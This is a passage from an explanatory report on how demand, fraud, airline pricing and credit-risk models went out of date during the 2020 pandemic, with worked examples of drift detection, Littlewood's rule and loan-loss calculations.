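| | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new/old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 0.916 | 0.275 |
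| In person | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.470 | 0.141 |
| Total | | | | | 0.416 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one category can't cancel a fall in another. The result, about 0.42, is well above the usual alarm level of 0.25.

A high index means that the inputs have changed, but the predictions may still be right. Suppose 0.5% of online payments and 0.1% of in-person payments are fraudulent. If the online share of payments rises from 20% to 50%, the overall fraud rate rises from 0.18% to 0.30%, but a model that learned the rate for each kind of payment is still right about both. If the online share instead stays at 20% and the online fraud rate triples, the model underestimates online fraud by two-thirds, but the index for this input is zero because the share hasn't changed.

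The index is computed for one input at a time, so it can miss a change in how inputs combine. Engineers can find such changes by training a classifier to tell old data from new. They label each old case 0 and each new case 1, leave out the real outcome, train the classifier to predict the label and measure its AUC on held-out cases. An AUC near 50% means that the classifier can't tell the two periods apart. In the example, a classifier with the payment channel as its only input has an AUC of 65%. If someone picks one new and one old payment at random, only the new one is online in 40% of pairs and only the old one in 10%. The other 50% are ties, which count as half, so the AUC is 40% plus 25%.

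The classifier also detects differences that need no repair. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier for every pair of days in three months of Belgian shop payments from 2015. The days fell into four groups that closely matched the calendar: working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and school holidays. A bank that compared each day with the day before would therefore get an alarm most weekends, so it would do better to compare Sundays with Sundays.

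Input alarms had the opposite problem in March 2020, because so much changed at once, as in the airline's bookings. When every input sets off an alarm, engineers can't tell which change is damaging the predictions or what to repair, and they already knew about the lockdown from the news. Such alarms are more useful for catching subtle faults, such as a broken data feed that corrupts a single input.

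### A detector tested on the 2007 credit crisis

Even with outcomes, an error rate can miss concept drift if changes in opposite directions cancel out. Zhang, Bui and Apley (2022), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, propose watching the direction in which each new case would push the model's parameters. This push is called the score, and it is the gradient of the log of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. In a logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes, the score for the coefficient of an input x is:

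score = (y − p) × x

Here p is the predicted probability of default, and y is 1 if the customer defaulted and 0 otherwise. The scores average zero over the training data, because fitting stops when no change in a parameter would improve the fit. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, the average moves away from zero.

Suppose a lender has equal numbers of homeowners and renters and predicts a 5% chance of default for each. The true rates then change to 8% for homeowners and 2% for renters. If the lender treats everyone as safe, it is still wrong about 5% of customers, so the error rate doesn't change. But if x is 1 for homeowners and 0 for renters, the average score for x rises from zero to 0.015.

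The detector keeps a moving average of the scores for each parameter. Each new customer has a weight of 0.001, so the average reflects roughly the last 1,000 customers. The detector then combines these averages into one number that measures how far they are from their normal values, allowing for how much each usually varies. The alarm limit is based on data from a calm period.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 196,587 credit-card customers of a large financial company, about 1.8% of whom defaulted within nine months of opening an account. They trained a logistic regression on data from 2003 to 2005, used 2006 data to set the alarm limit, and monitored the model from January 2007 to August 2008. The score alarm stayed on from about March 2007, nine months before the date the researchers give for the start of the crash. An alarm based on the model's error rate did not stay on until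 about January 2008. A neural network gave very similar results. The researchers counted each customer on the day the outcome became known, so the nine months of warning already account for label delay.

The alarm showed only that the model was going out of date, not that a crash was coming. One chart suggests that defaults among otherwise similar applicants had been rising since about June 2006. The test also covers only one company, and the researchers ran it long after the crisis.

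The method would probably have given little warning in 2020, because lockdowns changed behaviour within days, whereas the credit crisis had built up over many months. A customer who opened an account in March 2020 and kept paying would not have entered the data until December. A change in the mix of customers can also set off the combined alarm, because it changes how widely the scores vary. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend also charting the parameters separately.

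### What DoorDash built

DoorDash had no general system for detecting drift when the pandemic began. Its models had gone out of date before, and engineers had spent a lot of time tracing the causes (Chitlur, 2021, *Maintaining Machine Learning Model Accuracy Through Monitoring*). The company already logged every prediction with its inputs. Data scientists could use these logs to investigate a model once someone suspected a problem, but the logs didn't show which models needed investigating.

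The engineers considered fixed checks, such as a rule that no delivery should take more than an hour. They rejected them after interviewing the company's data scientists, who expected live data to differ from training data as soon as a model launched. Fixed checks might therefore have produced false alarms immediately. The engineers instead built charts of each input and prediction over time, with alerts when a figure passes a threshold.

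In the first version of DoorDash's monitoring system, data scientists had to choose what to monitor. The second version covers every model and input automatically, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which model will fail. It calculates averages, spreads and percentiles every hour, since daily figures hid the peaks at lunch and dinner. The company also records how often a default value replaces a missing input, because a model can keep producing plausible predictions after a data source fails.

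Teams can also track accuracy, but Chitlur notes that it may take weeks to learn the truth about a suspicious order. For the demand model that Cai retrained, outcomes are known within half an hour, so an accuracy alarm could have caught the March 2020 underprediction on the first day. Chitlur gives no figures for how much sooner the new system finds problems, and concedes that gradual changes may never cross a threshold.

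### The stopgaps of 2020

An alarm doesn't repair a model, and retraining takes time. Meanwhile firms had several ways to keep operating.

| Stopgap | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Staff know something that the model's inputs lack | Many people react to the same news |
| Simpler rule | Recent outcomes are a better guide than the model | The rule lags behind the next change |
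| Wider safety margin | Errors have grown in both directions | It costs money and leaves a one-sided error in place |
| Pausing automation | Decisions are few and mistakes are expensive | Staff can't keep up |
| Changed threshold | The model still ranks cases well | Nobody changes it back |
| More frequent retraining | Outcomes arrive quickly and the change will last | The model learns a passing event as normal |

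Changing the threshold was Instacart's quickest remedy, but it works only for models that output scores. A shop that uses forecasts to order stock is more likely to change the size of its reserve. If its forecast errors have a standard deviation of 40 packs, it needs a reserve of about 66 packs (1.64 × 40) to have enough stock in 95% of weeks. If the standard deviation grows to 120 packs, it needs about 197. But if the forecast is also 200 packs too low on average, the shop will still sell out in about half of all weeks.

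Some people favored simpler rules at the time. RetailWire's *Will old-time retailing skills fix the supply chain mess created by COVID-19?* (2020) argued that recent sales history was so distorted that older skills might give faster answers than highly automated systems. It offered no measurements, but the 2021 electricity competition lends this opinion some support, since most teams there failed to clearly beat the naive benchmark.

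Pausing automation is practical only on a small scale. At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, one buyer could be responsible for thousands of products before the company automated much of its ordering. Reviewing 2,000 products at two minutes each would take about 67 hours.

More frequent retraining can make forecasts worse if the latest data are unusual. Katz, in *How we knew COVID was over*, describes an Airbnb market where a large event led many guests to book earlier than usual. The forecasters refitted their model early, which set its baseline at the level of the surge, and the next two forecasts were too high. Refitting also fails when the model's structure is wrong. Airbnb's model estimated demand in small markets partly from larger ones that had once behaved similarly, but those markets diverged during the recovery. With refitting alone, errors were about three times their pre-pandemic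 level. Changing which markets the model learned from cut those errors by a little over half.

Katz's rule is to refit a model when its structure still holds but its parameters have drifted, and to rebuild it when it keeps missing in the same direction. If a miss is within the normal range, the forecasters leave the model alone. The rule is sensible but hard to apply in the first weeks of a shock, because lasting and temporary changes produce the same errors.

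Running two models at once postpones that decision. In *DriftSurf* (2020), Tahmasbi, Tirthapura and colleagues describe a method that starts a second model from scratch when the current one's error rises by more than a set amount. Both models then train on the new data, and the method predicts with whichever did better on the previous batch. After a trial period it keeps the better one. A false alarm wastes some computing time, whereas discarding a good model would also have reduced accuracy. The method generally did better than two competing methods on eight datasets, but it needs outcomes to arrive quickly.

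### Whether overrides helped

Manual changes were common in 2020. In a survey by the software seller Blue Yonder and WMG, part of the University of Warwick, 58% of retailers said they had needed a high degree of manual intervention. One of the people behind the survey told Modern Materials Handling how this could go wrong. Store managers who saw a product selling fast placed special orders. Each order was reasonable for one store, but together they exaggerated demand, and the warehouse quickly ran out. Its planners then had to override their own orders to suppliers.

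Overrides in general have a mixed record. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes, especially large ones, usually helped. The paper found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked. These averages may not apply to the first week of a lockdown, when every planner knew about the lockdown but no model had it as an input.

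Store staff can cause shortages when they cut an automated system's proposed order after a product has sold out. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines such cuts and attributes them to censored demand, meaning that sales were low because the product was out of stock, and staff mistook this for low interest. Blocking these cuts would reduce the shortages that stores caused themselves, with a reasonable increase in stock.

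Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* describes a test at Alibaba that was closer to pandemic conditions. Between August 2020 and November 2021, algorithms and human buyers each ordered stock for Alibaba's online supermarket, and nobody could override the algorithms. During disruptions, the buyers ordered more, but their products still sold out more often. The researchers' explanation is that large orders took longer to arrive when every retailer wanted stock, and that the algorithms allowed for this. If the buyers kept the products that were hardest to supply, that would explain part of the difference. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba, and even they thought people were still needed to deal with suppliers and manage promotions.

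Accuracy may also be the wrong test of an override. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where letting staff change the forecasts that fed the ordering software raised profit by 4.92% on average. It also found that better forecasts need not bring higher profits. One reason could be that a lost sale often costs more than a surplus pack, so an override that makes the forecast too high can still raise profit.

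### How well alarms predict a loss of accuracy

Recent studies give little reason to treat an input alarm as a sign that a model is failing. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew daily batches of records from unchanged census data for 30 days and set the stability index to raise an alarm at 0.2. The alarm went off on all 30 days with batches of 50, on one or two days with batches of 200, and almost never with batches above 250. Random variation explains these false alarms. With ten ranges per input, it produces an average index of roughly 9 divided by the number of records, or 0.18 for a batch of 50, and any of the data's 14 inputs could exceed the threshold.

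The old-versus-new classifier raised three false alarms in 30 days with 50 records and hardly any with 200. But it caught an artificial shift in people's ages on at most 46% of days, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two distributions, caught it on up to 90%. Singh concludes that stricter limits reduced false alarms from three statistical tests, but the full results show the same number of false alarms with and without the stricter limits. The experiment didn't measure whether any model lost accuracy.

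*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested whether alarms detect a model's decline, using simulated data for a mental-health classifier. The share of the model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%. Alarms on its 22 inputs occasionally went off before the drift began, and the number of alarms was unrelated to the size of the drift. Another input monitor never went off. An alarm on the model's errors went off soon after the decline began if outcomes were available immediately, but never went off during the simulation if outcomes were delayed by months or years.

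Supply-chain forecasting has a milder version of the same trade-off. In the test scenarios of *DriftGuard* (2026), an alarm based on errors caught 92% of drifts but took 12 days, while statistical tests took six but gave more false alarms. After severe drift, the forecast error rose from 4.8% to 21.7%, and automatic retraining brought it down only to 9.8%.

Newer monitors are designed to identify what kind of change has occurred. *What Changed?* (2026) presents one that distinguishes changes in the inputs from changes in their relation to the outcome. It took 500 to 1,650 cases to respond, with no false alarms or misses in the reported runs, whereas another monitor, WATCH, detected sharp changes after 34 to 51 cases. Waiting for 1,650 cases could take a small lender months, though the delay is trivial for a large bank.

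Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe a monitor meant to flag only harmful shifts in the data, without waiting for outcomes. It generates many slightly different versions of a model's last layer, all consistent with the training data. On ordinary held-out cases, it records how far the most divergent version's predictions are from the model's own. It raises an alarm if the versions' predictions differ unusually often on new cases, because the training data probably doesn't determine what the model should predict there. In tests on images and medical records, including predictions of which hospital patients would die within 14 days, the researchers report few false alarms when a shift was harmless and detection rates competitive with earlier methods.

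The guarantees of methods that compare versions of a model depend on assumptions about how the data change. If criminals triple the rate of online fraud while payments look the same as before, the versions will disagree no more than usual, and the bank will have to wait for chargebacks to discover the increase.

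## Airline and hotel pricing after bookings collapsed

Airlines and hotels could easily see in March 2020 that their forecasts had failed. Deciding what to use instead was harder, because they sell seats and rooms months ahead and have to set prices long before they know how many customers will come. Both industries rely on revenue management, in which software forecasts demand and sets how much of a fixed capacity to sell at low prices.

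### From past bookings to a fare

An airline sells the same seat at several fares. United Airlines' *UP from the Abyss* (2022), a presentation about the company's revenue management during the pandemic, includes a sample list of nine. The dearest is a refundable ticket at $600 with no advance-purchase rule, and the cheapest costs $50 but requires customers to book at least 21 days ahead. The software decides which of these fares to offer at any moment, in four steps:

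1. Draw a booking curve from past flights, which is the running total of bookings as departure approaches.
2. Correct past sales for censored demand, since some fares had sold out.
3. Forecast demand for each fare on each future flight. The software supplier PROS lists the main inputs in *COVID Task Force 7*: past bookings, bookings already made for the flight, the seats on sale, and holidays or special events.
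4. Calculate how many seats to hold back for customers who will pay more later.

The fourth step usually assumes that customers who pay less also book earlier. *An Airline Seat Management Model for a Single Leg Route* explains that low-fare passengers are mostly holidaymakers and high-fare passengers mostly business travellers, and that many airlines enforce this booking order with advance-purchase rules like United's.

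### Littlewood's rule

In 1972, Littlewood, who worked for the British airline BOAC, proposed a rule for selling seats on a flight with two fares. The textbook chapter *Single Resource Revenue Management with Independent Demands* still presents it as the solution.

Suppose the airline has already held back y seats and is considering one more. Selling that seat now brings in the low fare for certain. Holding it brings in the high fare, but only if more than y high-fare customers turn up. On average, the held seat is therefore worth:

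high fare × P(high-fare demand > y)

The airline should keep holding back seats as long as this exceeds the low fare. It should stop when the two are equal, which gives the rule:

P(high-fare demand > y) = low fare / high fare

With fares of $400 and $200, the ratio of the low fare to the high fare is one half, so the airline should hold back enough seats to meet the median high-fare demand, the level that demand has an even chance of exceeding. DoorDash's lopsided forecast followed the same reasoning. For flights with more than two fares, lecture slides from the University of Padua describe a common approximation that applies the rule to pairs of fares and adds up the results.

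If median high-fare demand on a 100-seat flight was 60 in 2019, the system holds 60 seats for high-fare customers and sells at most 40 at the low fare. If the median is now 5, it should hold only 5. The table shows the revenue from holding 60 seats and from holding 5 in three situations, assuming that high-fare and low-fare customers stay separate.

| Actual demand | Hold 60 seats | Hold 5 seats |
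|---|---|---|
| 60 high-fare customers, at least 95 low-fare | $32,000 | $21,000 |
| 5 high-fare customers, at least 95 low-fare | $10,000 | $21,000 |
| 5 high-fare customers, 30 low-fare | $8,000 | $8,000 |

In the second row, the old setting leaves 55 seats empty that the airline could have sold for $200 each. In the third, 65 seats fly empty whatever the system does. Through this rule, an outdated forecast therefore cost airlines little while planes were nearly empty, but much more once they had cut enough flights for cheap seats to sell out again. This fits United's account of the early pandemic, when it had far more seats than passengers and chose to "turn off" the forecasts.

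Airlines could still lose money on nearly empty planes by charging too little. If the five high-fare customers in the third row found the $200 fare open and bought it, revenue would fall to $7,000. Peter Belobaba, who studies revenue management at MIT, made this point in *Airline response to COVID-19* (2021), an article from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. When demand is low, how customers respond to price matters more than how many seats an airline reserves for high-fare customers.

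### The fall in travel

World air traffic was about 90% below normal in April 2020, according to figures from the airline trade body IATA in *Using forecasting to evaluate the impact of COVID‐19*. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on China's Airline Industry* reports that China's airlines carried 417.8 million passengers in 2020, down 36.7% from 2019. The UN World Tourism Organization counted over a billion fewer international tourists in 2020, a fall of 74%, according to *The Effects of Passenger Risk Perception During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Hotel occupancy in Italy had fallen by 96% by 21 March 2020, according to eHotelier's summary of a study by Guillet and Chu.

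US domestic flights were on average 61% full at the start of 2021, compared with 85% a year earlier. But this drop doesn't measure forecast errors, because airlines left some seats empty on purpose. INFORMS notes that most airlines had at first blocked middle seats, and Delta was still doing so.

The fall in bookings also overstated people's reluctance to travel, because many flights were no longer available. *Using forecasting to evaluate the impact of COVID‐19*, which studies Air France-KLM, attributes 57.4% of lost demand to passengers' unwillingness to fly and 42.6% to restrictions on supply. The researchers forecast what demand would have been without a pandemic, then subtracted the share that each group of passengers normally flew on the routes that closed. The supply share is probably too high, since some of those passengers would have stayed at home even if their flight had been running.

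### Why the other inputs didn't help

The pandemic changed when customers booked as well as how many did. If only the number had fallen, demand would have been fairly easy to forecast, because the booking curve would have kept its shape and a few weeks of sales would have been enough to estimate its new height. Garrow (2022), in *Innovations in Airline Revenue Management Since 2020*, reports that the average lead time fell from 80 days at the beginning of the pandemic to 30 days when travel was at its lowest. An Airbus executive put the booking horizon at around 10 days in October 2020, though this may be a different measure.

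Suppose half of a flight's passengers normally book at least 30 days ahead. A system that sees 20 bookings at that point will forecast 40 passengers. If only a fifth now book that early, the same 20 bookings mean that 100 people will eventually want to travel. Current bookings, which should have corrected for the outdated history, were therefore misleading too. Travel Weekly's *Pandemic prompts airline revenue management shake-up* describes historical data and current bookings failing together.

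Late booking had also suggested a business traveller whose employer would pay the fare. During the pandemic, business travel recovered more slowly than leisure, and holidaymakers booked late because border rules kept changing. The same lead time now indicated a different kind of customer, which was concept drift. *Airline OR Innovations Soar During COVID-19 Recovery* (Garrow, Lurkin and Marla, 2022) quotes a manager at Alaska Airlines who saw more holidaymakers than usual who were not sensitive to price, because they had saved up travel credits and paid leave.

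Cancellations made a booking a less reliable sign that a passenger would fly. Many airlines dropped their change fees, and the Turkish carrier Pegasus allowed unlimited free changes. Airlines also need to forecast no-shows, because they sell more tickets than seats in the expectation that some passengers won't turn up. United called its no-shows in the first months of the pandemic "wild".

Airlines could no longer forecast demand against a fixed flight schedule. Many had planned their schedules six to nine months ahead, but American Airlines was now making changes as late as three weeks before departure. Many carriers published a generous schedule and then cancelled flights that hadn't filled. The software supplier Amadeus points out that months of cancellations left gaps in the booking history. Passengers moved from a cancelled flight could also make the next one look unusually popular.

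Small hotels tend to use the simplest forecasting method, which is to predict a night's occupancy from the same date a year earlier (Heo, Viverit and Pereira, 2023, *Does historical data still matter for demand forecasting*). The method failed in April 2020, when its forecasts were far too high, and again in April 2021, when it relied on data from a month in which hardly anyone had travelled.

### A model that fell to guessing

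Garg and colleagues studied a model that an airline used to predict who would buy add-ons to a ticket. Engineers trained it on data from March to December 2019, when its AUC was 75%. In use after the pandemic began, its AUC fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

The engineers had tested the model with cross-validation, which holds out a different part of the training data in each of several rounds. All the held-out cases came from the same months as the rest of the training data, so even thorough cross-validation could not have revealed the problem.

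The bookings had changed in five ways. Customers booked closer to departure, travelled alone more often and bought more one-way tickets. Recorded lengths of stay moved towards zero, and flights became shorter because the airline itself was operating shorter routes. The airline records a one-way ticket as a stay of zero days, so ticket type and length of stay partly capture the same change.

A change in the mix of customers can lower AUC without any concept drift. If nearly everyone travels alone on a one-way ticket, the inputs barely distinguish one customer from another. Garg and colleagues also found concept drift, but they didn't calculate how much each change contributed to the fall in AUC or how much revenue the airline lost.

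They tried two detection methods with very different requirements. One, Fast Generalized Subset Scan, learns what normal bookings look like from the year to February 2020. For each value in a new booking, it calculates how rare a value that extreme was in that year, then searches for groups of bookings with too many rare values. It can examine the first batch of bookings after a shock, but it can detect only covariate shift.

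The other method, a causal forest, treats the pandemic like a drug in a medical trial. It uses many decision trees to estimate, for each kind of customer x:

effect of the pandemic = P(buys | x, during the pandemic) − P(buys | x, before)

This is a direct estimate of concept drift, but it requires outcomes and the shock's start date. The researchers trained the forest on bookings that included March to August 2020 and tested it on September. An airline that needed that much data would have waited six months for an answer.

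Garg and colleagues propose running the scan continuously. If the share of unusual bookings stays above a threshold, the airline would train the forest on the bookings since then. They also suggest repairs, such as giving the shifted cases different weights or training a separate model for each new pattern, but had not yet tested any of them. Deepair, which builds airline pricing software, funded the research and employed one of the researchers.

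### Managing without a forecast

A vice-president at the Dutch airline KLM said that the old booking curves were no longer relevant and that the training data for the airline's machine-learning models were no longer valid. INFORMS reports that many airlines at first went back to forecasting demand by hand. When *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (2019) proposed an automatic detector for unusual demand a few months before the pandemic, the airlines and railways its researchers looked at still relied on analysts to examine booking patterns manually. Manual review works when demand is unusual on a few flights, but in March 2020 it was unusual on almost all of them.

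There is less evidence about hotels. Duetto's *Reimagining Demand Forecasting For The Hospitality Industry* reports that executives complained their revenue tools "completely fell apart". Duetto sells a competing tool and gives no error figures.

Vinod (2021), in *An approach to adaptive robust revenue management with continuous demand management*, recommends that when no forecast is reliable, staff track measures such as revenue, market share and the number of customers turned away, and act as soon as an alert shows that one has departed from the plan. For example, a revenue management system should normally turn away a larger share of customers at cheap fares than at expensive ones. If it doesn't, it is probably selling too many cheap seats, and staff can correct this before the plane leaves. Price changes and promotions work almost immediately, while changes to the number of flights take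 weeks.

Vinod, a former chief scientist at the airline software company Sabre, also suggests minimising the largest possible regret instead of maximising profit. Regret is the difference between what the airline earned and the most it could have earned. Suppose high-fare demand on the 100-seat flight could be either 5 or 60, nobody knows which is more likely, and cheap seats always sell. Holding either 5 or 60 seats for high-fare passengers could cost the airline $11,000, while holding 33 limits the loss to $5,600.

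This calculation doesn't require a probability for each outcome, which nobody could estimate in April 2020. Vinod concedes that ordinary revenue management normally does better than such cautious methods in simulations, but those simulations assume that the inputs to revenue management are right. The paper describes the approach but doesn't test it on real bookings.

Zhang and Lu (2021), in *Forecasting hotel room demand amid COVID-19*, also avoided relying on a single forecast by preparing three scenarios for hotel demand. The scenarios differed in how long the slump would last, when governments would lift travel restrictions and when demand would return to the level forecast without a pandemic. Scenarios like these help a hotel plan staffing and cash, but the hotel still has to set a room price each night.

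### Short histories and the spiral down

Another option was to let forecasts learn faster from recent sales. Airlines told INFORMS they were looking for ways to base their forecasts on less historical data. In *COVID Task Force 2*, PROS discussed how fast an algorithm should learn under lockdown, and it changed its forecaster's learning settings. Amadeus said its system already used live sales for flights that had not yet departed, so it would adjust without starting over. In a supplier's case study, Scandinavian Airlines reported "some positive results" from a new Amadeus forecast, which is too vague to count as a measured gain.

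A system that learns quickly from a slump can keep underestimating high-fare demand after customers return, a problem that *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (2023) calls the spiral down. In the two-fare example, a system that has adapted to the slump holds only 5 seats for high-fare customers. When business travellers return, low-fare sales may already have filled the other 95, so the airline records five high-fare sales and turns the remaining customers away. Some travellers who would have paid $400 will also have bought the $200 fare while it was open. Unless the correction for sold-out fares accounts for both groups, the next forecast will again be too low, and the airline will keep selling too many seats at the low fare.

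The paper proposes calculating the minimum acceptable price for a seat directly from past bookings, without forecasting demand. This removes one source of error, but the method still has to learn from past bookings.

### Which parts of the past still held

Some travel habits had survived, and Americans still wanted to travel at Thanksgiving, for example. Garrow and colleagues describe how Fiig and Wittman separated the stable parts of demand from the volatile ones. Demand still differed between months and between days of the week as it had before, but the size of each market and the timing of bookings had become volatile. Fiig and Wittman estimated these last two from live flight searches and used them to adjust the historical forecast.

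Heo and colleagues tested a similar idea at a 32-room hotel on the Italian island of Elba. A common method, additive pickup, forecasts a night's bookings by adding the number of rooms typically booked in the remaining days to the number already booked. The typical number usually comes from recent weeks of the current year. The researchers averaged it with the numbers for the same time of year in 2015 to 2019, then compared the two versions from 1 July to 15 September 2020.

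| Days before arrival | MAPE, current year only | MAPE, with 2015–2019 added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 7 | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| 14 | 11.9% | 3.1% |
| 28 | 23.9% | 4.6% |

The typical error in forecasts made four weeks ahead fell from about nine rooms to about two. As at DoorDash, old data helped because it supplied the seasonal pattern, while current bookings supplied the level of demand. The gain was largest in July and September, when demand was rising or falling with the season. In August the usual version was already fairly accurate, with an error of 8.3% four weeks ahead.

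The result is weaker evidence about the pandemic than it seems, because a method that relies on recent weeks will probably lag behind the start and end of any summer season, and Heo and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison for an ordinary year. The hotel also had high occupancy in the summer of 2020, although its guests booked differently. The researchers acknowledge that the method may not work for a city hotel that depends on business travellers.

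Old data can also help if a company selects it by booking pattern instead of date. *On the selection of relevant historical demand data for revenue management* (Ahlberg, Mirkina and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for the ferry company Stena Line that compares the booking pattern of an upcoming departure with those of past ones and forecasts from the most similar. The method doesn't assume that this July will resemble last July, but its forecasts may be poor if no past departure looks similar.

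### Searches as an early signal

Searches for flights usually come before bookings and reveal demand that sales records miss, as searches for face masks did on the Chinese platform Beidian. Alaska Airlines used general web searches. Its bookings moved with searches for coronavirus dashboards during the first two waves and later with searches for "vaccine appointment", so the airline added such trends to its forecasts as a one-week-ahead signal. Lufthansa added case numbers and vaccination rates, and Southwest added the number of people passing through airport security.

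The largest reported gain comes from Sabre, where a researcher named Lakshmanan used a standard decision-tree method to forecast the size of the 250 largest air travel markets in North America. According to Garrow and colleagues' account of the conference talk, adding flight searches to past data cut the mean absolute percentage error from 17.7% to 6.3%. They don't specify whether the test covered pandemic months, so the gain may not apply to the collapse itself. Littlewood's rule also requires forecasting how many people will pay, for example, $400 for a particular Tuesday flight, which is much harder than forecasting how many will fly between two cities.

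Air Canada kept its existing system and gave its analysts advice based on a second forecast, produced by a neural network. Software looked for flights where the two forecasts differed. It might alert an analyst, for example, that the old forecast was too low for Monday flights two to three weeks before departure. On data from before the pandemic, this improved accuracy by more than 25% on average across 60 routes. During the pandemic, the developers also gave the network artificial data representing different speeds of recovery, but Garrow and colleagues report no accuracy figure for that version.

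It is harder to tell how these repairs affected revenue. When the pandemic began, Air Canada was running a live trial of a new demand forecast to compare revenue on routes that used it with revenue on routes that didn't. *Assessing the Impact* (2021) reports that revenue and flights changed so drastically that the airline could no longer measure the forecast's effect. Any airline that introduced a repair in 2020 had the same problem, because revenue was changing for so many other reasons.

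### The pandemic years as history

Once travel recovered, airlines had to decide whether to use data from 2020 and 2021 in future forecasts. PROS described using "data censorship" to keep pandemic bookings from distorting the historical data. Several airlines told Garrow and colleagues that they didn't want systems tuned to rare, extreme "black swan" events, though they saw value in keeping some of the new data sources.

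Air Canada switched back from manual to historical no-show forecasts only once the historical ones had become consistent and stable. It planned to apply the same test to demand forecasts, one market at a time. Switching one market at a time is safer than switching the whole network on a single date, because domestic holiday routes recovered long before many international ones. However, a stable forecast can still be inaccurate, for example if it is caught in a spiral down.

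United's 2022 plans included forecasting demand for whole markets before dividing it among flights, and rethinking how it estimated seasonal patterns. A forecast for a whole market draws on more bookings than one for a single flight, so it can pick up a change sooner. Amadeus has since combined a conventional forecast with an AI model that learns to correct that forecast's errors, and has tried a language model for markets with little or no booking history. Recent documents seldom explain how suppliers now handle the pandemic years. A system that keeps only the latest two or three years of bookings will have dropped 2020 and 2021, but one with a longer history still needs a rule for handling those years.

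## Credit scores and loan-loss models when defaults fell in a recession

In 2020, lenders forecast defaults that didn't happen, even though US unemployment reached its highest level since monthly records began in 1948. Credit scores and loan-loss models both failed, but to different degrees.

A credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay. The best-known American score, from the company FICO, runs from 300 to 850, and lenders use it to decide who can borrow and at what rate. A loan-loss model estimates how much a bank will lose on loans it has already made. Its inputs include a forecast of the economy, and the bank uses the estimate to decide how much money to set aside for losses.

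### A default forecast for April 2020

Suppose a loan-loss model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default in a year when unemployment is 4%. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, it adds 0.1 to the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default. The first official US unemployment figure for April 2020 was 14.7%, so the calculation is:

- log-odds at 4% unemployment = ln(0.02 / 0.98) = −3.89
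- increase = 0.1 × (14.7 − 4) = 1.07
- log-odds at 14.7% unemployment = −2.82
- predicted default rate = 1 / (1 + e^2.82) = 5.6%

If the bank has lent $1 billion and loses half of every defaulted balance, its expected loss rises from $10 million to $28 million. The calculation also extrapolates beyond the data, in which monthly unemployment had never exceeded 10.8%.

The table applies the same rule to three groups of borrowers and compares the predictions with the outcome if government support cuts everyone's odds of default by 30%.

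| Borrowers | Predicted at 4% unemployment | Predicted at 14.7% | Actual, with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1.0% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Medium risk | 2.0% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| High risk | 8.0% | 20.2% | 5.7% |

The predictions for 14.7% unemployment are about four times too high, so the model is badly calibrated. But the groups are in the same order in every column, so a lender who used the model only to choose the safest applicants would have chosen the same people. The ranking becomes less accurate only if a shock hits some borrowers much harder than others, for example if restaurant managers with excellent records lose their jobs while supermarket workers with poor records keep theirs.

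### Why missed payments fell

In the Federal Reserve note *Why is the Default Rate So Low?*, Dettling and Lambie-Hanson (2021) examined a 5% sample of American credit records. In the recession after the 2007 credit crisis, mortgage delinquencies (overdue payments) rose almost in step with unemployment. In 2020, delinquencies fell on mortgages and car loans. But when the researchers also counted borrowers in forbearance, which lets someone pause or reduce payments, the total closely followed unemployment.

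The CARES Act, passed in March 2020, let homeowners with federally backed mortgages pause payments for up to a year without penalty. Lenders offered similar pauses on many other loans. The Act barred lenders from reporting a paused loan as delinquent if the borrower had been up to date when the pause began. Some loans that were already delinquent before the pandemic were also paused, and lenders reported them as current. Because the records showed borrowers as current while they weren't paying, a model retrained on those records would have learned that job losses hardly affect repayment.

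Income support changed what people could afford. A family of four earning less than $150,000 received a one-off payment of $3,400, and unemployed people received an extra $600 a week until the end of July. Most of the unemployed people had more income than when they were working, whereas benefits replace about 40% of lost wages in a typical recession. This was concept drift, because losing a job no longer had the same effect on a household's ability to pay.

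House prices also rose by 6.7% between February and October 2020. They had fallen in the earlier recession, and many homeowners who lost their income could not sell their homes for enough to repay the mortgage.

Dettling and Lambie-Hanson compared counties between March and September 2020. Where unemployment was 4.5 percentage points higher, the share of mortgage borrowers in delinquency or forbearance was about 1.7 points higher. Where income support was more generous by a comparable amount (one standard deviation), the share was about 2 points lower. These are correlations, as the researchers caution, but they suggest unemployment still caused financial trouble that the delinquency figures no longer showed.

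Counting everyone in forbearance overstates that trouble. Cherry et al. (2021) found that a fifth of borrowers in forbearance kept making full payments, which suggests they used forbearance as backup credit. About 60% had left forbearance by May 2021. Those who remained tended to have lower incomes and had built up about $60 billion in postponed debt. The number of people who could not pay was therefore somewhere between the two counts.

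### Adjusting modelled losses by hand

Two sets of accounting rules require banks to set aside money for loan losses before they happen. Under IFRS 9, which applies in Britain, the European Union and many other places, the reserve for most loans covers the losses a bank expects over the next 12 months. If a loan has become significantly riskier since the bank made it, the reserve must cover expected losses over the loan's remaining life. CECL, which many large American banks adopted in January 2020, requires reserves for expected lifetime losses on every loan from the start. Under both, a worse economic forecast raises the reserve before any borrower misses a payment.

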